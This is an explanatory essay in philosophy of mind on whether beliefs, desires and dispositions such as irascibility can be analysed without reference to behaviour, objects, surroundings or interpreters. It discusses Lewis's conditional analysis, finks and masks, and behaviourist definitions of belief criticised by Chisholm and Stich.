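# Whether mental states can be analysed without reference to their relations to other things

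## What the question asks

Philosophers of mind try to say what it takes for someone to be in a mental state, such as believing, wanting, hoping or being in pain. They disagree about how much of the world the answer has to include. Some hold that a complete account of what a person believes need not mention anything outside that person. Others think it must include what she would do, what her belief is about, the people who taught her to speak, or even someone trying to make sense of her. The sentences "Ann is irascible", "Ann believes that it is raining" and "Ann wants an umbrella" will serve as examples.

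Vetter's *Dispositions without Conditionals* cites a dictionary definition of "irascible" as "easily provoked to anger or resentment". The word comes from the Latin *irasci*, to get angry. Ann can be irascible while she is asleep, and all through a calm year in which nobody crosses her. Besides Ann, "Ann is irascible" involves a kind of response and, on most accounts, a kind of circumstance that would bring it out, but it doesn't require any actual event. Philosophers call this sort of property a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances. The response, such as Ann's outburst or the breaking of a fragile glass, is the disposition's manifestation. Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* gives the usual form, which is that if a certain condition holds, the thing will enter or remain in a certain state, or is likely to. The manifestation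 may never occur, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) points out, nothing a thing actually does is necessary for it to have the dispositions it has. Most writers read "irascible" as "would get angry if provoked", but Vetter leaves out the circumstances and reads it as "can easily get angry", partly because the adjective names the anger and not the provocation.

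The sentence "Ann believes that it is raining" also specifies what Ann believes. Her belief is an intentional state, a mental state that is of or about something, whether or not that thing exists. (Intentional states need not involve intending to do anything.) What the state represents is its content, which determines how things must be for the state to be true or satisfied. Ann's belief is true if and only if it is raining. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* classifies such a belief as a propositional attitude, the kind of intentional state that people report with a that-clause. Ann can have this belief even when it is not raining, for example if she mistakes the sound of a neighbour's garden hose for rain.

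"Ann wants an umbrella" can be true even if there are no umbrellas, at least on one reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* explains that verbs of desire are ambiguous in this way. Ann may want a particular umbrella, the one she left on the bus, or she may want just any umbrella, in which case there is no particular umbrella that she wants. By contrast, "Ann is holding an umbrella" is true only if there is a particular umbrella she is holding. Whether a desire report is true can also depend on how the person thinks of the thing. A thirsty person who takes H2O to be a rat poison may want water and not want H2O. Some philosophers would rewrite the sentence about Ann with a that-clause, so that Ann wants that she have an umbrella, but *Advantages of Propositionalism* quotes Paul Thagard's view that animals desire food, not that they should have food,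 and that humans are usually the same.

Belief and desire can be called object-introducing concepts, because applying either brings in something that somebody believes or wants. Irascibility is not object-introducing in this sense, but the distinction is less sharp than it looks, because Ann's angry outbursts are directed at things, such as the waiter or the bill. Place also blurs the distinction in *Intentionality as the Mark of the Dispositional*, where he examines five features that philosophers have offered as marks of intentionality and argues that three of them, including directedness and the possible non-existence of the object, belong to dispositions generally. A fragile glass, for example, is in some sense directed at a breaking that may never happen. Unlike a glass that never breaks, however, Ann is mistaken if she believes that it is raining when the sky is clear.

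An analysis is a statement of what it takes for a concept to apply, in terms that do not presuppose that concept. "Ann believes that it is raining if and only if she takes it to be raining" is true but fails as an analysis, since anyone puzzled by believing will be just as puzzled by taking-to-be. Necessary and sufficient conditions are enough here, provided they are not circular. Paterson (2018), in *Doxastic Dispositions*, accepts such conditions because they give some insight into a concept. An analysis need not also break the concept into simpler parts, as some philosophers once hoped to do with knowledge.

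### Five things a mental state may be related to

"Without reference to other things" is ambiguous in at least five ways, and Ann's belief about the rain is enough to bring them out.

Ann's belief is related first to her circumstances and behaviour. She looked out of the window, and now she takes her coat and tells her brother to bring in the washing. An analysis that left out these relations would have to say what the belief is without mentioning what causes it or what it leads to.

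But she takes the coat only if she minds getting wet, so what she does also depends on her other mental states. Alston (1971), in *Dispositions and Occurrences*, gives the example of a man who believes that his boss is coming to dinner. He will buy some Scotch if he wants to please his boss, knows that his boss likes Scotch and knows that there is none in the house. If he wanted to annoy his boss instead, the same belief would lead him to run a different errand, or none. An analysis of the belief could refer to his wish and his knowledge, which are distinct from the belief, without referring to anything outside his mind.

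Ann's belief also has an object, the rain or the supposed fact that it is raining. It is hard to see how an analysis could leave this object out, because without it nothing would distinguish believing that it is raining from believing that it is snowing. A philosopher can try to explain in other terms what it is for a state to have that object, for instance by what Ann would do or by how her brain is organised.

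Ann grew up in a place where it rains, among people who call it rain. On some views, she could not have had her belief about rain without a background of that kind, and someone with exactly her brain but a different past might believe something else. Anyone who analyses belief without reference to surroundings, history or community must hold that what is inside Ann fixes what she believes.

Finally, there may be an interpreter, who attributes beliefs and desires to Ann to explain or predict what she does. According to interpretationism, to have beliefs and desires is to be well explained or predicted in this way. The opposing view is that Ann has her beliefs independently of any interpreter, who may or may not discover them.

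A philosopher can reject one of these relations and insist on another. Behaviourists defined mental states by what a person would do, so their definitions referred to circumstances and behaviour but not to hidden inner events. Someone who says that a belief is a structure in the brain wants nearly the reverse. Each might claim to analyse belief "without reference to other things" but mean something different by the phrase.

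### The duplicate test

The philosopher David Lewis provides a useful test for relations that reach outside the person. A property is intrinsic if anything that has it shares it with every exact duplicate, whatever surrounds the duplicate. Other properties are extrinsic. Suppose that Ann has a mass of sixty kilograms and that her sister has a baby. A particle-for-particle copy of Ann in a world where the copy has no brothers or sisters would also have a mass of sixty kilograms, but she would not be an aunt. Having that mass is therefore intrinsic, and being an aunt is extrinsic.

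The duplicates have to include merely possible ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) gives the example of being a popular man with a mass of 500 kilograms. If no man actually has that mass, then no two actual duplicates differ in whether they have this property, so it would count as intrinsic even though popularity depends on other people. The entry also warns against using "relational" as the opposite of "intrinsic". Most people have longer legs than arms, which is a relation between parts of one body, so a duplicate would have it too. The same could be true of the connection between Ann's belief about the rain and her wish to stay dry. An analysis of belief might therefore be entirely relational and still describe an intrinsic property of the believer.

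Lewis's test is one way to draw the line, though philosophers more often say that a thing has its intrinsic properties in virtue of how it is itself. The two formulations give different results in odd cases. But Theodore Sider, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, has argued that duplication is better suited to stating the view that a person's mental states depend on that person alone, which is the task here.

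Irascibility seems to be intrinsic. If Ann is irascible, a duplicate of her living in a convent where nobody ever provokes her is irascible too, even though she never loses her temper. Vetter makes the general point with a vase in protective packaging, which stays fragile because its fragility depends on the vase itself. She adds that this is an idealisation. At least some dispositions are extrinsic, since a city's vulnerability to attack depends partly on the defences outside it.

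Belief is a harder case. Having a true belief is plainly extrinsic, since Ann's duplicate could believe that it is raining on a dry day, but philosophers dispute whether duplicates can differ in what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* illustrates the difficulty with Ava, who believes that the French politician Lionel Jospin is a Socialist. Her belief is an internal state, one of what John Perry calls "local mental phenomena". Yet it seems to be essentially about Jospin, whom she may never have met, and it is unclear how a relation to someone else could be essential to a state inside her.

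### The concept and the state

Whether explaining a mental concept requires mentioning other things is a different question from whether the state it picks out consists in a relation to those things, though the two are easy to confuse. Anyone who explains the word "irascible" has to mention anger, and most would mention provocation too. But irascibility seems to be something a person shares with any duplicate, whether or not anyone nearby is angry or provoking.

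Philosophers have often confused the question of what mental states are with the question of how to analyse our concepts of them. Stich, in *Folk Psychology*, says that Descartes and Hume asked what sort of thing a mind is, whereas the behaviourists asked how to analyse the concept of mind. The most influential book of the behaviourist period was Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which argued that much of what people take to be hidden mental events is really dispositional. Alston noticed that Ryle and several of his critics assumed that if the concept of, say, enjoyment is dispositional, then enjoyment itself cannot also be something going on inside a person. Alston thinks that this does not follow.

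He calls a predicate "purely dispositional" if applying it to someone means the same as asserting one or more conditionals about how that person would react to various situations. Even if "believes that the plane is leaving" is such a predicate, it is still generally true that things have features our concepts of them leave out. A person can have a serviceable concept of an oak tree that includes nothing about sap. Closer to the case of belief, people might have a concept of electric current only as whatever comes from a certain kind of friction and shocks a finger on the wire. Their concept would consist entirely of causes and effects, but the current itself could be a stream of moving particles. Similarly, the phrase "the banker who lives next door" picks out a man by where he lives in relation to the speaker, but the man does not consist in living there.

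To get from here to a conclusion about belief, Alston needs a rule for when two descriptions pick out the same state. He proposes to count two states only where they would make different contributions to what the thing does and undergoes. He rejects the rule that descriptions with different meanings always pick out different states, because it would multiply states endlessly. A window pane would have a separate state for each force and angle at which it would shatter. Someone who believes that a plane leaves for Paris at 11:30 would board it if she wanted above all to get to Paris and thought it the only way. She would try to plant a bomb on it if she wanted above all to stop every plane to Paris and thought bombs would do it. The rejected rule would count a separate state for each such reaction, and Alston objects that no one acquires all those states by acquiring one belief. On his own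 rule, the pane's disposition to shatter is the same state as its crystalline structure, because the disposition contributes nothing that the structure doesn't already contribute. Similarly, if some feature of the brain underlies all the reactions that go with a belief, the belief is that feature, even though nobody who uses the word "belief" means anything about brains.

On his account, a brief disposition can also be an occurrence, even if it does not change while it lasts. A steady flash of light is an occurrence in this sense, and so would be a few seconds of attention to a tennis stroke.

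Alston calls his rule for counting states a reasonable choice but does not claim to have shown that it is better than every rival. He also says in a note that hardly any of the concepts Ryle discussed are purely dispositional. Paterson denies that a disposition is ever identical with the structure that underlies it, because even a single instance of a disposition can have more than one underlying structure. If he is right, Ann's irascibility is not a feature of her brain, and neither is her belief if it is a disposition. But this objection would undermine only the last step of the argument. The examples of the oak tree and the current do not depend on any rule for counting states, and they are enough to show that we cannot infer a state's nature from our concept of it.

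A concept that mentions nothing else may also pick out something relational. People weighed grain for thousands of years, thinking of weight as a property of the grain itself, before anyone learned that weight depends on a gravitational field. So even if nobody can define belief without mentioning behaviour, beliefs could still be inner states. Likewise, discovering an inner state behind every belief would not supply a definition of belief.

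### What depends on the answer

The answer affects how we explain action. If Jay wants to avoid Sally and hears that she will be at the party, his friends will predict that he stays at home. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dominant view today is that explanations of such actions are causal, so Jay's belief and desire cause him to stay at home. But his limbs respond to what goes on in him, not to where Sally really is. If what he believes depends partly on people and events far away from him, we need to explain how that part of his belief makes any difference to what he does.

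The answer also affects how we compare minds. Galileo believed that the earth moves, and so does a schoolchild today. If the object of a belief determines which belief it is, they believe the same thing. If its connections with all their other beliefs matter just as much, it is doubtful that they do, or that any two people ever share a belief.

The question affects what evidence would show that an unfamiliar system has a particular mental state. If wanting to go out is just a set of dispositions to behave, then observing a dog for long enough, under enough different conditions, would show whether it wants to go out. But if believing that it is raining requires past contact with rain, or with people who talk about rain, then someone could study an AI program's every response to questions about the weather and still not know whether it believes that it is raining. She would also have to find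 out where its words came from.

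## Defining irascibility by what a person would do

On the simplest definition of irascibility, Ann is irascible if and only if she would get angry if someone provoked her. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) uses an irascible man as one example of how philosophers used to define dispositions in general. On this view, a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way to a stimulus if and only if it would respond that way if it underwent the stimulus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the simple conditional analysis. Applied to Ann, it refers to what might happen to her and how she would react, but not to any structure inside her.

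The definition cannot be tested until "provoked" is spelled out. If it means "made angry", the conditional is true of everyone, and everyone is irascible. So the definition has to describe provocations without mentioning anger, such as someone contradicting Ann, keeping her waiting or taking her seat. Even then, nearly everyone would get angry at something. A mild man may fly into a rage whenever someone mentions his stepfather, but nobody would call him irascible if nothing else made him angry.

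Ann's irascibility seems to depend on how many provocations would make her angry, and how slight they could be. One person can be more irascible than another, but a plain conditional is simply true or false of each person. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman therefore define dispositions by a proportion of cases, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. A case is a possible situation described so fully that it settles everything causally relevant to the response. Ann is irascible if she would get angry in a suitable proportion of the cases in which someone provokes her, and more irascible than her brother if her proportion is greater than his. But there are infinitely many cases, and nobody has a clear standard for comparing infinite sets of them. Some cases should presumably also count for more than others, since how Ann would take a late bus matters more to her temper than how she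 would take an insult on a space station.

Speakers usually set the threshold for irascibility by comparison with other people. Someone who counts as irascible among monks might seem even-tempered among football managers. Plausibly, the speaker's context fixes how short a temper the word requires, but whether Ann's temper is that short depends on Ann. If "irascible" instead meant "more easily angered than most of the people around her", Ann could stop being irascible by moving to a town with angrier people. Similarly, in most conversations "poisonous" means poisonous to humans, although speakers don't name a species.

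The response is as hard to specify as the provocation. An irascible person may shout, slam a door, go silent or send a long email. Philosophers call a disposition "multi-track" if it has many triggers or many manifestations, and they usually trace the idea to Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle points out that Jane Austen could describe Elizabeth Bennet's pride in *Pride and Prejudice* only by showing what Elizabeth would do, say, think and feel in many different kinds of situation. Daniel Dennett, in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, draws a comparison with a bank balance, which governs all sorts of dealings between a bank and its customer. Someone can know everything worth knowing about bank balances without knowing what machinery the bank uses to maintain them.

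### Carnap, Hempel and Ryle

Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel had expected such definitions to do much more. As logical empiricists, they held that a sentence about the world is meaningful only if observations could count for or against it, and in the 1930s they applied this to psychology. Their view, logical behaviourism, was that every meaningful sentence about a mind can be translated into purely physical terms. Hempel treated "Paul has a toothache" as shorthand for a list of things one could check: Paul weeps and makes certain gestures, he says "I have a toothache" when asked what is wrong, a dentist would find a decayed tooth, and Paul's blood pressure and nervous system show certain changes. Carnap similarly analysed the sentence that a certain man is excited, which is close to Ann's case. He took it to mean that the man's body was in a state that involved a fast pulse, fast breathing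 and agitated movements in response to certain stimuli. Both philosophers allowed these translations to mention the inside of the body, provided that someone could in principle observe it.

The word "if" gave them trouble because their logic contained only the material conditional, which is true whenever its first part is false. If the definition of irascibility uses that conditional, a saint whom nobody ever provokes counts as irascible. Carnap instead used what philosophers call a reduction sentence: if someone provokes Ann, then she is irascible if and only if she gets angry. This kind of sentence no longer makes the saint irascible, but it leaves open whether he is, and whether Ann is during a year when nobody provokes her. Carnap accepted that he had not eliminated the dispositional word. Others kept looking for a full definition in the same logic, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia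 of Philosophy, most philosophers eventually gave up and turned to counterfactual conditionals. These concern what would happen if someone provoked Ann, whether or not anyone does.

Ryle used counterfactuals freely, but not to translate psychology into physics. He described what people do in ordinary terms, such as boasting or sulking, and he included thoughts and feelings in his description of Elizabeth Bennet's pride. Philosophers disagree about whether he wanted to define mental concepts by conditionals at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* records his reputation as a philosophical behaviourist, and Place (1999) discusses a "hypothetical analysis" of dispositional statements as part of Ryle's behaviourism. Julia Tanney, whom *Ryle and Behaviorism* (2012) quotes with approval, denies that he had a programme of analysing mental predicates into conditionals. She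 seems right at least that he had no definitions of the kind Hempel wanted, since Ryle called intelligence "indefinitely heterogeneous", and a definition of it would therefore be an endless list.

But Ryle did claim that dispositional statements are not reports of states of affairs, whether observable or unobservable (quoted in Crane's 1995 *Introduction* to a debate about dispositions). If he is right, "Ann is irascible" entitles her friends to expect certain outbursts and to explain them afterwards, without describing any state she is in.

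### When the conditional gives the wrong answer

Suppose a doctor follows Ann about with a drug that would make her placid, and he will give it to her the moment anyone provokes her. Nobody has provoked her yet, so he has not given her the drug, and she is still irascible. But she would not get angry if someone provoked her, because the doctor would give her the drug and it would remove her irascibility.

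C. B. Martin published the first case of this kind in 1994, using an electric wire and a device he called an electro-fink. The wire is live, but if a conductor touched it, the device would immediately make it dead. Philosophers now call a disposition "finkish" if it would vanish as soon as anyone tested it. The device can also work in reverse, making a dead wire live if a conductor touches it. Likewise, the doctor might be waiting to drug Ann's even-tempered friend Ben as soon as someone insults him, which would make him irascible. Ben would get angry if someone provoked him, but he is not irascible now.

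One might object that if the drug takes a moment to work, Ann is still irascible when the insult arrives, so it seems she should get angry. If it works instantly, the story may be too fantastic to prove anything. Lewis answers that a disposition often needs time to take effect because something has to build up first, and he includes vexation among his examples. A few seconds may pass between the insult and the outburst, and a doctor who acts within them can remove Ann's temper before it shows, so the drug need not work instantly.

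Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen keep the simple definition and reject the description of such cases. On their view, Ann is not disposed to get angry when provoked while the doctor is beside her. She is disposed only to get angry when someone provokes her and nothing of that kind interferes. Lewis argued against this sort of reply with the case of a sorcerer who watches over one glass from a production line and will make it unbreakable if anyone strikes it. The other glasses are exact duplicates of it and are plainly disposed to break. If dispositions depend only on what a thing is like in itself and the laws of nature, the sorcerer's glass is disposed to break too. Similarly, an exact duplicate of Ann without a doctor is plainly disposed to get angry. Choi and Gundersen's view implies that Ann loses that disposition whenever the doctor comes into the room and regains it whenever he leaves,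 which is hard to believe.

Her brother protects people from it by gentler means. Whenever someone provokes her, he puts a hand on her arm and makes her laugh, and the anger never builds up. He doesn't change her temperament, but while he is there it is false that she would get angry if someone provoked her. Philosophers call such an obstacle a mask, because it blocks the manifestation without removing the disposition. The packaging around Vetter's vase is another mask. Masks are common, so it is hard to dismiss the counterexamples as science fiction.

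These cases also count against Ryle's open-ended list. Ann would not shout, slam the door or go silent with her brother at her side, so the conditionals on the list would all be false of her at once. Adding "other things being equal" does not obviously help. Several critics complain that nobody can specify which things have to be equal except by saying "unless something stops her". The definition would then be that if someone provoked Ann, she would get angry unless she didn't, which is also true of the saint.

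### Lewis's repair

Lewis mends the definition by bringing in something about Ann herself. When an irascible person loses her temper, the provocation is one cause and some property of hers is another, perhaps a feature of her nervous system. He calls such a property a causal basis for the disposition, and different people may have different ones. Applied to Ann, his definition is roughly this:

Ann is disposed to get angry when provoked if and only if she now has some intrinsic property B that meets this condition. If someone provoked her and she kept B for long enough, the provocation and her having B would together cause her to get angry, and no other intrinsic property of hers would be needed.

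Because of the clause about keeping B, the doctor is not a counterexample. If someone provoked Ann, she would lose B. But if someone provoked her and she kept B, say because the doctor dropped the syringe, she would get angry. Both conditionals can be true, because it is more far-fetched that he drops the syringe than that he does his job.

B also has to be a cause of the anger. Otherwise B could be Ben's red hair, since Ben too would get angry if someone provoked him and his hair stayed red, because the doctor has the drug ready for him. The last clause covers a subtler case. Suppose Ben already has the racing pulse and loud voice needed for an outburst, but lacks the readiness to take offence, which the drug would supply. His physiology would be among the causes of his anger, but it would not be enough without that readiness, and he is not irascible until someone provokes him.

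The definition cannot be repaired simply by saying that an irascible person is one who would get angry if someone provoked her and her intrinsic character did not change at all. A woman who underwent no intrinsic change during an insult would not have heard it. Lewis rejects the equivalent definition for a glass on the same grounds, because a glass that underwent no intrinsic change when someone struck it would not even vibrate, let alone break.

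The repaired definition still fails in the case of Ann's brother. If someone provoked her while he was there, she would laugh instead of getting angry, even though she kept every relevant feature of her nervous system. Schlosser, in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, agrees that Lewis solves the problem of finks but not that of masks, and proposes a further revision. Lewis himself thought it was enough to describe the stimulus more carefully. On this approach, a poison is disposed to kill those who swallow it without the antidote, and Ann is disposed to get angry when someone provokes her and nobody makes her laugh. But if her brother's presence means that she lacks the simpler disposition to get angry when provoked, she differs in that respect from a duplicate who has no brother. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this conflicts with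 the principle Lewis used to defend the sorcerer case, that duplicates have the same dispositions.

Other people would get angry if provoked, but for the wrong reason. Whenever Ben's sister hears someone insult him, she tells him that she has sold his car. An insult would lead to an outburst, partly because of Ben's own nature, but he is not irascible. Lewis holds that some dispositional concepts require the response to come about by a direct and standard process, and others do not. A styrofoam dish is not clearly fragile just because someone who hates styrofoam would tear it up on hearing it struck. HIV, however, is a lethal virus even though it kills by letting other infections in. "Irascible" seems to be more like "fragile", since the anger has to be a response to the insult, not to the news about the car.

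Manley and Wasserman's proposal, which relies on proportions, handles the cases involving doctors, brothers and sisters better. Most of the possible situations in which someone provokes Ann include none of these people, so she would still get angry in enough cases. However, the proposal still has the problem with infinite sets mentioned earlier. Gebharter (2021), in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, concludes that no conditional account yet deals satisfactorily with all the counterexamples.

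None of these definitions easily settles whether Ann is irascible when she restrains herself, and her family might well disagree about it too. Suppose she has trained herself so thoroughly that an insult now triggers a habit that changes her mood before any vexation builds up. Lewis allows that a thing can be disposed in opposite ways at once, so for him Ann might be disposed both to get angry when provoked and not to. Choi denies that a thing has a disposition if something intrinsic to it would remove the disposition whenever it was tested, so he would say that Ann has cured herself of irascibility.

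### Outbursts that never happen

The repairs all relate Ann to possible provocations and outbursts, and none requires an actual one. Some empiricists wanted more, and Crane mentions Nelson Goodman's search for a criterion that would assign dispositions on the basis of actual occurrences. Crane objects that such a criterion would leave no room for dispositions that never show themselves. He borrows D. H. Mellor's example of engineers at a nuclear power station, who take precautions because the fuel is disposed to explode. Their precautions are not baseless just because they always work. Ann's friends may likewise have good reason to seat her far from her uncle at a wedding, even if she never raises her voice that day.

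It can seem odd for an event that never happens to be part of what Ann is like now, and D. M. Armstrong thought that it was not really part of it. He held that some non-dispositional property of a glass, such as its structure, together with the laws of nature, makes it true that the glass is fragile. Martin thought that dispositions do not need a different kind of property to support them, but he agreed that a disposition is actual even when its manifestation is not. Ryle disagreed with both if he thought that nothing about Ann's present condition has to make it true that she is irascible. That is difficult to accept, because if Ann and Ben have both had a calm year and only one of them is irascible, something about them should make the difference.

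### Whether duplicates must share a temper

Lewis's argument about the sorcerer assumed that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. As part of his case that dispositions require an intrinsic basis, he describes Willie, a weak pacifist whose very large brother is neither weak nor a pacifist. Anyone who picks a fight with Willie will get hurt. Lewis wants to attribute this disposition to the brother rather than to Willie, because the property that would cause the harm is intrinsic to the brother.

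Jennifer McKitrick argues that some dispositions are nevertheless extrinsic. One much-discussed example, from Sydney Shoemaker, is a key disposed to open his front door. If he changes the lock, the key can no longer open the door, although the key itself has not changed. A defender of Lewis's principle can reply that the key was only ever disposed to open locks of a certain type, and still is. McKitrick rejects this reply. Her other examples include weight, visibility and recognisability. A person who becomes famous becomes easier for strangers to recognise, even if her face stays the same. Park disputes both McKitrick's definition of an extrinsic disposition and her examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sides with McKitrick, however, and it is hard to see what intrinsic disposition could take the place of recognisability in this example.

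If she is right, we cannot conclude that irascibility is intrinsic just because it is a disposition, and we have to look at the particular case. Being infuriating is a disposition to make other people angry. A man who infuriates one family might charm another, so one duplicate of him could be infuriating while another was not. Irascibility, by contrast, is a disposition to become angry oneself. If Ann moved in with the second family, she might lose her temper less often, but only because fewer things there would provoke her.

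Dispositions often come in such pairs, and Lewis uses this fact to explain how one of a pair can be finkish when the other is not. Suppose Ann is disposed to get angry when her brother whistles, and his whistling is disposed to make her angry. The doctor now stands ready to calm her permanently at the first note. Ann's disposition has become finkish, but the whistling's has not. The whistling is still disposed to anger Ann as she would be if she had not changed, though it will never get the chance. The doctor's arrival changes neither disposition, but it does affect whether anyone will see them at work.

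### Whether dispositions are directed at something

If irascibility is intrinsic and need never show itself, its relation to anger seems to resemble the relation between a thought and its object. In 1986, C. B. Martin and Karl Pfeifer argued from such resemblances that the usual ways of characterising intentionality fail to distinguish mental states from the dispositions of purely physical things. They concluded that philosophers had characterised intentionality badly. Place accepted much of their evidence but concluded that intentionality is the mark of dispositions, mental or not. George Molnar later defended a similar view under the name of physical intentionality.

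Place compares a pane of glass that is liable to break with a man called Joe who wants to eat an apple. The breaking and the eating are both indeterminate in a way that no actual event could be. If the pane broke, it would break at a particular time and into a particular number of pieces, but it is not liable to break at any particular time or into any particular number. Similarly, Joe need not want an apple of any particular size. Ann's temper is also indeterminate in this way, since she is liable to have outbursts without being liable to have them at 4.15 or towards any particular waiter.

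Someone who accepts all this can still hold that a pane of glass's directedness is weaker than a thought's, if only because the glass cannot be mistaken. Place found another difference. Joe may want the red apple on the left without wanting the apple that Jane picked, even though they are the same apple, and Place could not construct a convincing parallel for the glass.

Another difference is that a disposition, as Place describes it, is directed at its own manifestation, whereas a thought can be about almost anything. If Ann believes that Brutus stabbed Caesar, her belief may be a disposition that she manifests when she answers a quiz question. But the belief is about the stabbing, not her answer. So even if every belief is a disposition, it is usually about something other than its manifestation.

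### What the anger is about

Irascibility differs from fragility because it is a disposition to get angry, and anger, unlike the breaking of a glass, can be about something. Ann is angry with the waiter for overcharging her, and she may be wrong about the bill. There may be irritable moods with no particular object, but an irascible person's outbursts usually have one. So the response in the definition of irascibility is itself a state that is about something, and none of the definitions so far explains what it takes to be in that state. Lewis's definition leaves a blank for the response, and filling it with "get angry" doesn't explain what anger is.

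This does not make irascibility extrinsic. A duplicate of Ann in another restaurant would get angry with another waiter and would be just as irascible, because being irascible does not require anger at any particular person. It is, however, a problem for behaviourists who hope to define irascibility without mentioning mental states. They could replace "gets angry" with a list of physical signs, such as a racing pulse and a raised voice. But Ann might show the same signs if she were frightened, or if she had run for a bus and was shouting at the driver to wait. The natural way to distinguish anger from these cases is to say that an angry person takes someone to have wronged or thwarted her, which is a kind of belief.

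## Trying the same definition on belief and desire

A behaviourist might hope to define Ann's belief about the weather in the same way that the simplest definition defined her temper. On this proposal, Ann believes that it is raining if and only if she would take an umbrella if she went out. The definition mentions a circumstance and a response, and the response, unlike anger, at least looks like plain behaviour.

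But Ann might enjoy getting wet, and leave the umbrella at home even though she can hear the rain. So the definition needs a clause saying that she wants to stay dry, and each further repair also adds a belief or a desire. She would still leave the umbrella behind if she thought it leaked, so she must also believe that it would keep her dry. She might believe that and care more about not looking fussy in front of a friend, so she must have no stronger wish that conflicts with taking it. She also has to recognise the umbrella, because she would walk past it if she mistook it for a walking stick.

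The original definition is also too broad. On a dry day Ann would take the umbrella if she had promised to return it to her brother, or if she wanted some shade. To exclude these cases, we would have to say that she would take it to keep the rain off, which again describes what she believes and wants.

Starting from desire is no easier. Suppose we say that Ann wants to stay dry if and only if she would take an umbrella whenever it rained. This fails if she hasn't noticed the rain, so the definition has to say "whenever she believed that it was raining". It must also require that she believes the umbrella would help and has no stronger conflicting desire.

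Defining belief in terms of desire is circular, because the definition of desire needs belief. Taking beliefs one at a time doesn't help either. Ann's belief about the rain and her belief about umbrellas each lead her to take the umbrella only if she also has the other. Chisholm, in *Perceiving*, and Peter Geach, in *Mental Acts*, published versions of this objection in 1957.

Finks and masks arise here too, but they are a separate problem. Going out might let Ann see the rain and give her a belief she didn't have before, much as the doctor's drug would give Ben a temper. But the repairs to the umbrella definition use the concepts of belief and desire themselves, whereas the definition of irascibility could be repaired without using the word "irascible". One response is to define all of a person's beliefs and desires together, as Lewis later did. Another is to look for some behaviour that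 reveals a belief whatever else the person believes or desires.

### Signs and expectations

Chisholm examined several attempts of the second kind. Franz Brentano, a nineteenth-century philosopher, had held that only mental phenomena are directed at objects that need not exist, and Chisholm defended a version of this thesis, restated as a claim about language. He called a simple sentence with a that-clause "intentional" if neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the clause is true or that it is false. "James believes that there are tigers in India" passes this test. We sometimes use such sentences about machines, such as "the cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12", but we can replace that one with a sentence about which slip comes out when someone presses which keys. Chisholm thought that we could not do the same for James without inventing terms needed only for psychology. For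 example, we could say of a man who takes something to be a deer that his "perceptual environment is deer-inclusive", but this would explain nothing.

Some psychologists had tried to explain such states by the way animals respond to signs. On their view, a bell is a sign of food to a dog if it affects the dog in a similar way to food. Chisholm asked how similar the effects have to be. If one shared effect is enough, everything is a sign of everything else, since any two stimuli cause some nerve activity. If the bell must have all the effects of food, it is a sign of food only if the dog starts eating it. If it must have effects that only food can have, then only food can be a sign of food.

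The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's definition had a similar fault. He proposed that a man takes something to be a dog if he is in a bodily state that he is in whenever a dog stimulates his senses. Being alive is one such state, so every living person would always be taking something to be a dog. Reichenbach then required the man to have all the neural properties that he must have whenever a dog stimulates his senses. This version allows the man to mistake a fox for a dog, but he could never see a dog and take it for anything else.

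R. B. Braithwaite suggested, roughly, that a man believes something if he will act in a way that tends to get him what he wants when it is true but not when it is false. Chisholm's counterexample is the people who rightly believed that the water below Niagara Falls is deep and wished to survive a trip over the falls, but did not act in a way that tended to make them survive. Braithwaite would also have needed a definition of wishing that did not rely on belief.

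Chisholm thought expectation offered the behaviourist the best hope. Suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. Perhaps this means he is in a bodily state that meeting her there would fulfil, or that failing to meet her would disrupt. A psychologist might explain fulfilment as reinforcement, and disruption as surprise or shock. But if Jones meets his aunt and takes her for somebody else, he may still be surprised, so the definition must require him to recognise her. If he believes the railway station is the bus station, meeting her there may surprise him too. If he isn't concerned about her, he may feel nothing either way. Adding that he looks for her brings in another intentional term, and even then a more pressing desire may distract him.

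These are the same repairs the definition needed in the case of Ann's umbrella. Chisholm allowed that reinforcement and frustration might be enough to describe some simple expectancies of infants and animals, and that someone might one day explain human belief in terms of them. He claimed only that, until someone did, there was some justification for accepting Brentano's thesis. His argument works by elimination and is persuasive mainly because each definition fails for much the same reason.

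### Saying yes

According to Stich, in *The Theory-Theory*, Carnap first proposed defining belief this way: John believes that snow is white if he is disposed to respond affirmatively to "Snow is white" or to a logically equivalent sentence. On this view, Ann believes that it is raining if and only if she would say yes if asked. The definition seems promising because she would say yes whether she likes or hates the rain, and whatever she thinks of umbrellas.

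Ann would not say yes if she wanted her brother to go out without a coat and get soaked. Stich also imagines that John might expect a truthful answer to provoke violence. To exclude such cases, the definition must require that Ann wants to tell the questioner what she thinks, believes that answering is a way to do so, and has no stronger desire that stops her. These conditions mention beliefs and desires, so the definition is circular again. Stich reports wide agreement that no behavioural definition of a psychological term can avoid this circularity.

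Ann must also understand the question. If she speaks only Portuguese, she may believe that it is raining but not be disposed to agree to the English sentence. She may also say yes to a sentence she has misunderstood, without believing what it says. Private assent is not enough either. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* points out that people sometimes feel that a sentence is true without really understanding it, or because they are deceiving themselves.

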